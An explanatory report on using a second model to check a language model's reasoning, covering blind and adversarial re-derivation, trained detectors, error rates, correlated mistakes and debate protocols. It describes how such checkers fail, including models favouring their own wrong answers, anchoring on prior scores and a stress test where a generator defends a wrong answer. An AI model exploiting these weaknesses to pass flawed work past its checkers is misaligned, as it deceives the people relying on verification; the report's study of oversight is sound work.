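# Checking a language model's reasoning with a second model: re-derivation, trained error detectors and how they fail

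## What it means for one model to check another

Checking a language model's reasoning with a second model is a way to find errors when nobody has the correct answer. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that responds to questions by generating text one fragment at a time. On a problem with several steps, it usually writes out the steps and then states a result. Its wrong results read as fluent and orderly as its right ones, and people often ask it questions whose answers they can't easily check themselves. There is no answer key, as there is for an exam, for a reading of a contract, a patch to a payroll system or a new lemma.

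People use a second model to check a language model's answer. In this report, the generator is the model that produced the answer, and the checker is any second model, or second call to the same model, that judges that answer. Many papers call the generator a solver or prover, and the checker a verifier, critic or judge. How far to trust the checker's approval depends on how it checks and which errors it shares with the generator.

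### Three kinds of check

Suppose the generator is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. It adds the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 and answers 41. The correct count is 33, because eight numbers (12, 24 and so on) are multiples of both, and the sum counts them twice.

In a blind re-derivation, the checker works out the question from scratch without seeing the generator's answer. Someone then compares the two results and flags the answer if they differ, for example if one is 33 and the other 41. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of problems from theoretical physics research, uses the strict form, in which the solver sees only the problem statement. A mismatch does not prove the generator's answer wrong. In PHYRD's review procedure, a disagreement may come from a solver's error, ambiguous wording or a defective reference solution. With two models and no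 reference, the checker may be the one that is wrong. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a checker that merely produces another fluent solution can overturn a correct answer.

In an adversarial re-derivation, the checker sees the answer and is told to refute it by reworking the steps. For example, it tries the number 12, finds it in both groups and rejects the answer 41. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) prompt their checker to assume that the solution is wrong and look for the reason by testing it against the problem's conditions, constructing a counterexample and trying boundary cases. If the checker disputes the solution, it has to supply a corrected one. Surviving one such attack is weaker evidence than a proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) sets up an "adversarial pair" for economic theory, in which OpenAI's Codex attacks claims that Anthropic's Claude proposes. When an attack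 fails, a human still has to confirm that Codex didn't miss an error.

A detector is a checker trained on labelled examples to flag or score errors. It might give the line "so 41 numbers qualify" in the generator's working a score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score each step. Some detectors return only a number, while others write a critique before giving a verdict.

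These names are not standard. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has a prompt called "Blind Re-Derive" that hides the derivation but shows the checker the claimed final answer. That is not blind by the definition above, since a checker with 41 in its input can end up working towards 41. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses the term "cross-model review", which specifies who does the checking but not how. Many real checkers are mixtures. The verifier in *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for physics computations, sees the claim and the results it rests on, and is told to re-derive the claim by another route where feasible. The grading prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) instead tells the checker to inspect the given steps and not to write a fresh solution. It is therefore more reliable to compare papers by what the checker saw and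 was told to do than by the label.

### Two ways to be wrong

A checker can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). Suppose a generator answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and the checker's verdicts fall out like this:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 7 (false rejections) | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 (false acceptances) | 18 | 30 |
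| All answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, which in the example is 12 of 30, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it fails, 7 of 70, or 10%. The checker's verdict is right 81 times out of 100, compared with 70 for a checker that accepts everything. A more useful number is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 63 of 75, or 84%, compared with 70% before checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the verifier gain, which is 14 points here.

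Judging a checker requires both the rate at which it passes wrong answers and the rate at which it fails correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, finds that model-based checkers tend towards accepting answers, but it cites one detector, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of correct ones.

Most papers report these errors as "false positives" and "false negatives", but they don't all use the terms the same way. Lu and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a false positive. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term the same way in *Verification Mirage*, as does *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) for flawed proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) addresses the same task but uses "false positive" for the rejection of a valid proof. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning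 with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses it for a solution that reaches the right final answer by flawed reasoning, which comparing final answers cannot catch.

The divisor varies too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 33.6%, dividing the 168 wrong answers that a language model accepted by all 500 maths answers it judged. The table above divides by the wrong answers alone, which would give a higher rate here unless all 500 were wrong.

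False rejections often result from differences in form or convention. In the same experiment, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including one where the model had written 0.028672 and the key had the equal fraction 448/15625. Sometimes the label is wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined the apparent false rejections by GPT-5 mini and stronger models and found that most pointed to real, critical errors that the human annotators had missed. Both rates are therefore only as reliable as the ground truth, which is the correct answer or label established independently of the models under test.

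### Why checking looked easier than solving

Checking that x = 2 is a root of x³ − 4x² + x + 6 = 0 takes one line (8 − 16 + 2 + 6 = 0), while solving the equation takes more work. Much of the hope for model checkers rests on examples like this, where an answer is easier to check than to find. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factorization, where multiplying two primes is trivial but finding them from their product is not. *RLVE* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where a short program can check a filled grid against the rules. Long arguments seem to be similar, since the generator must find a series of steps that reaches the conclusion, while the checker only has to test each step.

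For plain facts, checking should be easier than answering because it takes recognition rather than recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. But after further training on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer while still confirming both the old and the new, so a checker in that state passes outdated answers.

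In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to hard math problems, and they consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is somewhat encouraging, but a checker that passed every step would score exactly the share written correctly. Beating that score means only that the model rejected more bad steps than good ones, and it could still have missed most of the bad ones.

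The cubic equation also shows where the advantage stops. Suppose the question asks for the largest root and the generator answers 2. Substitution confirms that 2 is a root, but the largest root is 3, and the checker can discover that only by looking for the other roots, which is most of the original problem. When a question has a single correct answer, the checker can always solve it and compare, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out. But then checking takes as much work as solving and is prone to the same errors. Where many answers are acceptable, checking can be harder than solving, because the generator has to find only one of them, while the checker must judge every borderline case.

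Other answers can't be checked by substitution. If the question is which lung shows fluid on an X-ray, the answer "left" gives the checker a hypothesis but no new evidence, so it has to find the fluid in the image again. Jin and colleagues, who study medical images, argue that checking then becomes another judgement of nearly the same problem, with a plausible answer attached. The checker also has to interpret ambiguous wording again. "Divisible by 4 or by 6" could mean "but not by both", in which case the count is 25. A checker that adopts the generator's reading may correct the arithmetic without correcting the misreading. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks and found that models which solve problems better generally also check better, which is consistent with checking being much like solving in these cases.

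### What independence means

A shared error is one that the generator makes and the checker also makes or accepts for the same reason. Two models that share a misreading will agree, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

The exact notion needed here is conditional independence. Take the wrong answers only. Two checks are conditionally independent if, among these answers, knowing that one check accepted does not change the odds that the other did:

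P(both accept | wrong) = P(first accepts | wrong) × P(second accepts | wrong)

Two checks are conditionally independent if their verdicts are independent among the wrong answers and, separately, among the correct ones. The two groups are treated separately because competent checkers agree most of the time by both being right, and that agreement is harmless. If each check passes 40% of wrong answers, two conditionally independent checks together pass 16%. If both fail on the same answers, together they still pass 40%, so the second check catches no additional errors.

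How well a single checker catches a generator's errors depends on how often it fails on the same cases. Blind re-derivation tolerates some of these shared failures, because two different wrong answers, such as 25 and 41, still raise a flag. It misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving every wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. Repeated checks would be conditionally independent if that probability were the same for all wrong answers, but they are not if some errors get through nearly every time, and running more checks does not change that. Han concludes that the false acceptance rate has to be measured on the generator's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that this generator tends to make. The 2.0%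 for AceMath-7B-RM was measured on artificially corrupted answers, so it may make the detector look better than it is. A rate measured on an older, weaker generator may do the same, since Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of stronger generators are harder to detect.

None of this follows from how the models are set up. Song distinguishes four properties of a review: the checker has no access to the conversation that produced the answer, it reviews in a single pass with no memory of earlier rounds, it has no subordinate role, and it is a different model, typically from a different developer. An engineer can confirm all four from the configuration, but the checker can still accept every error that matters. Song notes that using a different model guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. Using the same model in a separate session guarantees even less, because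 this clears the conversation but leaves the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged. All six models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh session and without being told which model had written the answer.

### Checks that go outside the models

Every check so far ends in a model's judgement. The alternative is to check against something that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a program's output, a proof checker, a measurement or the source document. For the counting question, three lines of code that test each number from 1 to 100 print 33, which settles the arithmetic but not what "or" meant. If a model wrote the code, the code also reflects that model's reading of the question.

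Such checks can take little compute. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests intermediate mathematical claims while the generator is still writing, without calling another language model, and finds a violation in 22–72% of wrong answers, depending on the generator. The other wrong answers contain nothing that the check can catch. Some claims are never stated in a testable form, some tests time out, and a claim that is true only under the problem's special assumptions can fail a test that omits them.

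Running code tests only the inputs that somebody thought to try. As *PHYRD* notes, a numerical case can disprove a general claim but cannot prove one. Formal verification covers all inputs, but it checks the program only against a written specification, which may be too weak. For example, if a sorting routine's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, the routine can satisfy it by returning an empty list. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) classifies weak conditions on a program's inputs and results as incomplete output from the language models that wrote them. It identifies incomplete output by merging it with a hand-written solution and checking whether verification then succeeds.

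A proof kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. It relies on a model's judgement about as little as any check can, but its guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) traces the steps for automated solvers that issue checkable certificates: a model translates the question into formal terms, the solver returns a verdict, a sound checker validates the certificate, and a model translates the verdict back into prose. Either translation can be wrong even when the verdict is correct. A valid statement may also have little value, and *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in an idealized setting, that even a perfect verifier provides no information about which valid statements are the valuable ones.

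A measurement determines one quantity for one object under one set of conditions. It leaves open whether the instrument was working properly and whether the answer was about that quantity.

Automated comparison with a source document, which sounds like the simplest check, still produces both false alarms and missed errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of made-up figures with human labels. Six of the detector's seven false alarms for blatant fabrication were faithful figures written as "$X million", which its pattern matching could not handle. It also missed 46.6% of the subtler errors, in which a magnitude had no basis in the source. Even a perfect comparison would pass an accurate summary of a mistaken balance sheet, because it doesn't check whether the source is correct.

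## How to run a re-derivation

A user asks the generator how many ways six people can sit round a table if two of them must not be neighbours, treating seatings that differ only by rotation as the same. The generator starts from all 5! = 120 seatings. To count the ones in which the two people are neighbours, it treats them as a single block and gets 4! = 24. It then subtracts to get 5! − 4! = 96, which is wrong, although the plan is sound and the working is tidy.

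A re-derivation of this answer has seven steps: freeze the answer, open a fresh session, decide what the checker sees, ask for a different route, compare the results in a fixed form, settle any disagreement, and record the outcome.

### Freezing the answer and opening a fresh session

Freezing an answer means saving the question, the answer and the working before the checker starts, so that the verdict applies to one known version. If the generator can keep editing during the review, the checker may approve a draft that differs from the one the user receives. *Solver Agent* holds back its proposed answer until a final review approves it, and any later change cancels the approval. *VADE* (2026), a system that builds test questions from professional documents, sends a defective task back to the earliest step that the defect affects, and reviews of the old version do not carry over. *PHYRD*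 compares digital fingerprints of the blind solution and the review with the final files. The drawback of freezing is that even a small correction requires a new check.

The checker should start in a new session, without the conversation that produced the answer. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it over many rounds. The critic usually keeps its conversation history so that it can track whether the writer has dealt with earlier objections. When it accepts a proof, a new critic without that history must accept it too. On one problem from FirstProof, a set of ten research problems with no published solutions, the critic with the history accepted the draft in seven rounds, and the new critic rejected it every time. Human referees later judged the solution incomplete.

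That is a single problem, and the same system made mistakes on others. A critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim its cited papers did not support, and on another problem the critic kept rejecting a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. In Song's experiment, reported below, review in a fresh session was only slightly better than a first review in the original conversation, but clearly better than a second review there.

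The checker needs a fresh session, which should not reveal whether anyone has already passed or doubted the answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that model judges' scores shifted when the judges saw earlier low scores, even though the experimenters had assigned those scores at random. Access to evidence does not prevent this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from an "expert" pre-screening. That judge scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

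### What the checker sees

In a blind re-derivation of the seating problem, the checker would receive the problem and the rule about rotations, but not the answer 96. That answer can't influence its work, so if it also arrives at 96, the match is some evidence that the answer is right, though not much if both models tend to make the same mistake. The checker must be capable of producing a full solution, and it has to produce one for each check.

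The "Blind Re-Derive" prompt of Gemp and colleagues shows the checker the answer but not the working. This is easier to organize because a single call solves the problem and compares the answers, and the checker can recognize when two differently written answers are equal. But using one call to solve and another to compare takes little extra computation and hides the answer from the checker while it solves the problem.

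*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) argues the opposite, that the checker should see the answer. According to the paper, a model working from scratch focuses on a problem's obvious conditions and neglects the implicit ones, while testing a specific candidate answer reveals the condition it violates. The paper's theoretical argument assumes this, and the assumption suits some questions better than others. A proposed timetable can visibly break a rule, but 96 is a plausible count, so the checker has to redo the counting to find an error.

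To locate the faulty step, the checker needs to see the working. Gemp and colleagues also have a prompt for this, in which the checker acts as a proof auditor, breaks the solution into steps and verifies each one to find the first that fails. The risk is that fluent working can lead the checker to accept a faulty step. Some systems reduce that risk by showing the checker only part of the material. *Solver Agent*, for example, gives its step reviewer one claim and the entries it depends on.

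Song withheld the original request instead. The weaker reviewer models did slightly better (by 2.2 and 3.0 points) when they were given only the finished text or code, and the strongest did no better, but Song did not test these differences for significance. A checker that isn't given the request also cannot detect when the work answers a different one.

Controlling the checker's input does not guarantee that it will re-derive the answer. Zhou and colleagues had to sort checkers' responses by whether the checker had worked out its own solution, in full or in part, or had only inspected the candidate's. The main sign is whether the checker says what the correct answer is. If it accepts a solution without stating its own result, it has not done a re-derivation, whatever the prompt requested. It is worth reading a few responses to see which kind the checker produces.

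It is best to decide before the check begins what information each role will receive. *VADE* sets these limits in advance for each role. The role that rebuilds an answer does not receive the reference analysis, and the solver receives neither the reference analysis nor the scoring rules.

### A different route and a fixed form

A checker that also subtracts the seatings where the two people who must stay apart are adjacent has to count the same block, and it can omit the same factor. A checker could instead seat the other four people first, in 3! = 6 ways. This leaves four gaps, and the two people can take different gaps in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so the total is 6 × 12 = 72. This method never treats the two people as a block, so the checker can't omit the factor for their order within one.

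When a second route is not feasible, the step reviewer in *Solver Agent* can instead test the claim on special and boundary cases. *CausalSmith* (2026), a system for research on causal inference, requires a less novel derivation but a more detailed comparison. Its mathematical reviewer re-derives each step the argument depends on from the definitions, compares the two derivations term by term, and reports every difference. This helps locate an error, which comparing final answers does not.

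Requiring a new route may make the problem harder, in which case the checker makes more errors of its own and raises more false alarms. In a blind check, the instruction "do not count by subtraction" also reveals a little of the generator's working, though not its answer.

The two results then need a common form, because differences in notation can look like disagreements. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract facts from electronic component datasheets, a second annotator worked blind from the datasheets to rebuild the answer key for 25 claims, and answered 23 of them. Most of the mismatches came from notation. After the researchers normalized it, the numbers matched on 21 of the 23, and only one genuine disagreement remained. The researchers also found that the instructions had leaked an answer, because they used "1.7" as a formatting example and 1.7 happened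 to be in the key for one of the claims.

For the seating problem, a suitable form is "one whole number; rotations count as the same seating, mirror images as different". Without it, a checker that treats the chairs as numbered would correctly report 432, six times 72, and the comparison would flag a false error. Any formatting example should be a value that cannot be the answer. For algebraic results, software can compare the answers. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models write problems for one another, tests whether two expressions are symbolically equivalent.

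### Settling a disagreement

When one derivation gives 96 and the other gives 72, it is better to find the step that accounts for the difference than to ask a third model and take the majority answer. A majority vote favours whichever mistake is most common.

The two answers differ by 24, the same number that the generator subtracted, which suggests it should have subtracted 24 twice. The two neighbours can sit in either order, so the number of seatings to remove is 2 × 4! = 48, and 120 − 48 = 72. A smaller table confirms this. With three people, everyone sits next to everyone else, so the correct count is zero. The generator's method gives 2! − 1! = 1, while the corrected method gives 2! − 2 × 1! = 0. Anyone can follow this argument, whichever model produced it.

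*MathDuels* handles disagreements roughly this way. When a solver's answer differs from the problem author's, a verifier receives the problem, the author's answer and the set of distinct answers with their reasoning. It first decides whether the problem has a unique solution and, if so, which answer is correct. That answer replaces the author's, and a problem without a unique solution is not scored. Each distinct answer appears only once, so the number of solvers who gave it doesn't affect the decision. The verifier is still a model, whereas *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, uses a human expert to compare two independent translations of each puzzle into formal constraints. The expert also reviews puzzles on which the translations agree, because both may contain the same misreading.

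*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides some evidence on what the arbiter should do with an objection. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition there was no critic, and the judge heard only the proposer's defence. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The judges there tended to summarize the critic's disagreement without checking it, and the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because there were so few pairings and both weaknesses occurred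 together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Still, it is a good reason for the arbiter to demand a counterexample and run it. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so testing one objection properly seems to be enough.

### Recording the outcome

The record of the seating check should contain the question with its conventions, both answers, both methods, each model's name, version and input, and the argument that settled which answer was correct. *Solver Agent* keeps such a record as a ledger that only grows. Every entry lists the earlier entries it depends on, so a researcher can trace a conclusion back to its assumptions. A rejected step stays in the ledger, along with the verdict against it and the step that replaced it.

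An audit of the data in Song's study found that 360 sessions had no raw model output. In one run of 30 sessions, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song discarded the run. The audit also found 14 failed calls that had been scored as reviews with no findings. In practical use, the same mistake would mean recording a crashed checker as an acceptance.

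### Blind or adversarial

The blind form protects against anchoring, but a flag shows only that the two final answers differ, such as 72 and 96. The blind form also requires a single final value to compare, which a proof or a contract review doesn't have, so the only options for that kind of work are the adversarial form or a step-by-step version of the blind form.

An adversarial checker can point to the line "4! = 24" and explain what is missing from it, but a model instructed to find errors tends to report some that aren't there. In the economic-theory work of *Theorist Toolbox*, the checker flagged standard conventions as mistakes, objected to a lack of generality where none was needed, and made too much of degenerate cases. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers raised 1,995 complaints that matched no planted error. A rough keyword count attributed 187 of them to gaps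 in the reviewer's own knowledge, including 136 claims that some feature or tool in the text did not exist. Some of the other complaints may have been real defects that nobody had planted. Severity labels were little help in sorting the complaints, because the reviewers marked 70.0% of the correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of the unmatched ones.

The two forms work well together when the blind re-derivation goes first. If the results differ, a model with access to both derivations can then run an adversarial re-derivation to look for the step that explains the difference. If the same session does both in the reverse order, the blind re-derivation is no longer protected against anchoring.

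### Requiring at least one challenge

The adversarial form can also fail by accepting too easily. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes prover-verifier deliberation, a protocol that makes the checker question an answer claim by claim. The generator (the prover) picks an answer and supports it with three to five short sub-claims that can be checked separately. The checker (the verifier) sees these and a brief explanation, but not the generator's private reasoning. It accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the most doubtful sub-claim, and the generator has to defend that sub-claim or revise its answer. After 12 turns without a decision, the protocol counts the answer as rejected. For the seating problem, one sub-claim would be that the two people are neighbours in 4! of the seatings, and a good challenge would be to ask in which order they sit.

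The protocol reports an answer only if the checker accepts it and the generator never changed it. Everything else goes to a stronger model or a person. Sedoc and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as checker. They then tried a stricter version in which the checker must issue at least one challenge before accepting. The precision of the reported answers rose from 84.2% to 89.9%, while the share of questions reported fell from 77% to 65%. The number of model calls per question rose from about three to about six.

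An appendix to the paper gives a separate set of runs on the same questions, and those results suggest the opposite. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Answers reported | Reported answers that are correct | Wrong answers reported | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs, standard | 77% | 84.2% | 24 of 46 | 24 of 152 |
| Main runs, challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | 13 of 40 | 42 of 158 |
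| Appendix runs, standard | 55% | 93.5% | 7 of 51 | 46 of 147 |
| Appendix runs, challenge required | 51% | 91.1% | 9 of 47 | 59 of 151 |

Requiring a challenge withholds more correct answers in both sets. It is unclear whether it also catches more wrong ones, because the results from the two sets conflict and the difference between the sets is larger than the effect of the requirement. The case for requiring a challenge is clearer when one model plays both roles in a single response. That version accepted every answer without the requirement, and with it, 83.9% of the answers it reported were correct.

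A simpler method did at least as well in the main runs. Sedoc and colleagues sampled Sonnet 4.6 eight times and reported an answer only when all eight samples agreed. This produced answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The two methods make partly different errors. On the 107 questions where the eight samples agreed and the stricter deliberation also accepted the answer, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

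Re-derivation depends on a checker that knows the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, only 15.2% of the Sonnet 4.6 answers that Haiku 4.5 accepted were correct, 7.1 points lower than for the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it vaguely recognized and accepted what it could not evaluate at all. When GPT-5.5 generated the answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, accepted answers were again correct more often than the rest, at 59.0% against 31.0%.

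The protocol also assumes that the generator is defending its best answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds two stress tests in which the generator is told to defend a wrong answer. It argues that a model can serve as a checker only if its chance of accepting a false claim stays below a known limit whatever strategy the generator uses, and that good average performance is not enough.

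### Two protocols from research

*Theorist Toolbox* relies on a person to filter out invented objections. The author checks the algebra behind every objection Codex raises to Claude Opus 4.8's results before accepting or dismissing it. Valid objections tend to include a concrete counterexample or identify a specific step that does not follow, while spurious ones tend to be about conventions or missing technical conditions.

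The author tried this on the design of incentives that discourage grade inflation at universities, and Codex overturned three claims. A small counterexample showed that a property supposed to hold in every outcome held only on average. A derivative that Claude had not computed proved that the payments could not balance. A special construction was unnecessary because the standard method already had the property in question. Simulations served as a further check. The test covered one problem, one pair of models and one operator, and the author warns that the resulting mathematics remains unverified.

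*Solver Agent* uses two kinds of review, both done by models that are separate from the solver and have their own software for computation. The step review covers one claim at a time. The reviewer restates the claim in its own terms, examines whether the cited entries support it, and attempts an independent check. If it rejects the claim, the solver must replace it and redo whatever depended on it. But the solver decides which steps are important enough to send, so a step it wrongly considers routine does not get a step review. The full-solution review is meant to catch these omissions. It works backwards from the final answer to the problem statement, looking for missing steps, unrecorded assumptions and reliance on material the solver has since replaced. It also recomputes some key quantities. The developers say the system is more reliable than an ordinary chat interface, but that its approval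 does not certify that a solution is correct.

### One model twice, or two models once

Anyone who can run two reviews has to decide whether both should come from the generator's own model. Song (October 2026) tested this on 30 artifacts, all in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song compared ten ways of reviewing the artifacts, using each three times per artifact, for 900 sessions in total. In four of the ten, Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request. The reviewers worked from a list of things to check, so these reviews were closer to the adversarial form than to the blind one.

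For a single review, the choice of model made no significant difference. Song scored reviews by F1, which is high only when a review finds most of the planted errors and raises few other complaints. GPT-5.4 reached 32.3%, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session 28.6%, and Opus 4.6 in the original conversation 27.1%. Only a second pass by Opus 4.6 in the original conversation, at 21.7%, differed significantly from the fresh-session review. Opus did better on code and all the outside reviewers did better on the tutorials, which hints at specialization, but Song did not test these differences for significance.

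The difference was clearer with two reviews. One review by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). This gain of 14 points is statistically significant, but it may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the change of model. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 points.

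The study has several other weaknesses. A single generator planted all the errors, and no independent annotator confirmed them. The study used only one reviewer model at each level of ability, so it cannot separate the effect of ability from the effect of the particular model. The records without raw output are those of the Opus 4.6 reviews, including the reviews in the main comparison. The headline figure also comes from a favourable run. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Opus pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

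Language may also have skewed the result. In the run behind the headline figure, Opus 4.6 wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the software that matched findings to planted errors relied on Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found. Nobody audited the software by hand. When Song repeated the comparison on published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair gained 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

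Even taken at face value, the result shows that the two models missed the same errors more often than chance would explain. In that run, Opus 4.6 found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. If their successes had been unrelated, the two together would have found about 64%, but they found 56.7%. Both models missed the remaining 65 of the 150 errors.

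## When the re-derivation repeats the original error

Suppose the generator overlooks the word "round" and seats the six people in a row. There are 6! = 720 orders, and the two people are neighbours in 2 × 5! = 240 of them, so it answers 480. A checker that makes the same mistake but uses the other method lines up the remaining four people in 4! = 24 ways and puts the two into different gaps. A row of four has five gaps, counting the ends, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to place the two, and 24 × 20 is also 480. Both calculations are correct for a row, but the answer to the original problem is 72.

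The three-person test that caught the earlier mistake won't catch this one if the checker also assumes the seats are in a row. In a row of three, the two people can sit at opposite ends in two ways, and the generator's method gives the same count, 3! − 2 × 2! = 2.

Re-deriving the answer by a different method protects against mistakes in the steps, but not against errors that both derivations start from, such as a misreading of the question, a wrong definition or constant, a false fact that both models learned, or a misperceived image.

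### Two looks at the same image

Jin and colleagues studied misperceived images using six vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and five sets of questions about medical images. After a model answered a question, the researchers gave the unchanged answer back to the same model in a new session, along with the image and the question, and asked whether the answer was correct. A separate step established which answers were actually correct: a language model compared each one with the dataset's reference answer. A human expert checked 100 of the resulting labels and agreed with 98.

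On average across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the checkers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, and in 27 of the 30 combinations the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate.

These small open models, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, judged images. In a sampled comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical ones. The rates are therefore weak evidence about larger models or about text. The study's experiments on where the false acceptances come from are more useful.

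When the models solved the questions again without seeing their first answer, 79.0% of the new answers to wrongly answered questions were the same as the original error or compatible with it. This suggests that the checkers had not merely been swayed by the proposed answer. Among 1,503 wrong answers examined more closely, blind re-derivation corrected 125 (8.3%), repeated the error in 1,138 (75.7%) and produced a different or unclear error in 240 (16.0%). Because a different error also disagrees with the first answer, comparing the two answers could have caught about a quarter of the wrong ones.

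On one dataset, PMC-VQA, the researchers used blind re-derivation as a filter and withdrew an acceptance whenever the new answer disagreed with the old one. The false acceptance rate fell only from 72.5% to 64.9%, while the false rejection rate rose from 14.8% to 18.7%.

The image affected the checkers' verdicts but did little to help them separate right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced it with the most similar other image in the dataset, the checkers withdrew about a third of their acceptances, keeping 66.4% of the false ones and 70.4% of the correct ones. The test is imperfect because a very similar image may show the same finding. In a separate test on 194 cases, marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it did not reliably improve the verdicts.

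Jin and colleagues had six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers, collecting 122,364 verdicts, and found that all six favoured their own errors. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers in general accepted each generator's errors, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had produced it. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

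Part of this is a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong ones. The difference varied widely between models, and MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio, showed almost none. The cause could be shared blind spots, a familiar style of answer or something else.

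Besides misperceiving the input, a model may accept whichever answer it is shown. In 255 cases where Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer and a different one was available, the researchers asked it to judge the second answer. It accepted both in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was yes and the other no. Hiding the answer from the model prevents this, but it cannot make the model see something it missed the first time.

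### Turning a disagreement into a measurement

Jin and colleagues propose a fix called MirageCheck, which reexamines only the answers the checker has accepted. Its three stages, Contrast, Measure and Bind, all use the same model in separate sessions.

In the question about which lung shows fluid on an X-ray, the accepted answer is "left". In the Contrast step, the model answers the question again without seeing "left". If it answers "right", it then receives both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as which lung has a blurred lower edge. In the Measure step, a new session receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes. In the Bind step, another session receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which is the original, and picks the one that the observation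 supports. "Left" stays accepted only if this session picks it.

The second answer determines what to look for but does not count toward the final decision, because a second answer from the same model is often no better than the first. Even a wrong second answer can point to the feature that decides the question.

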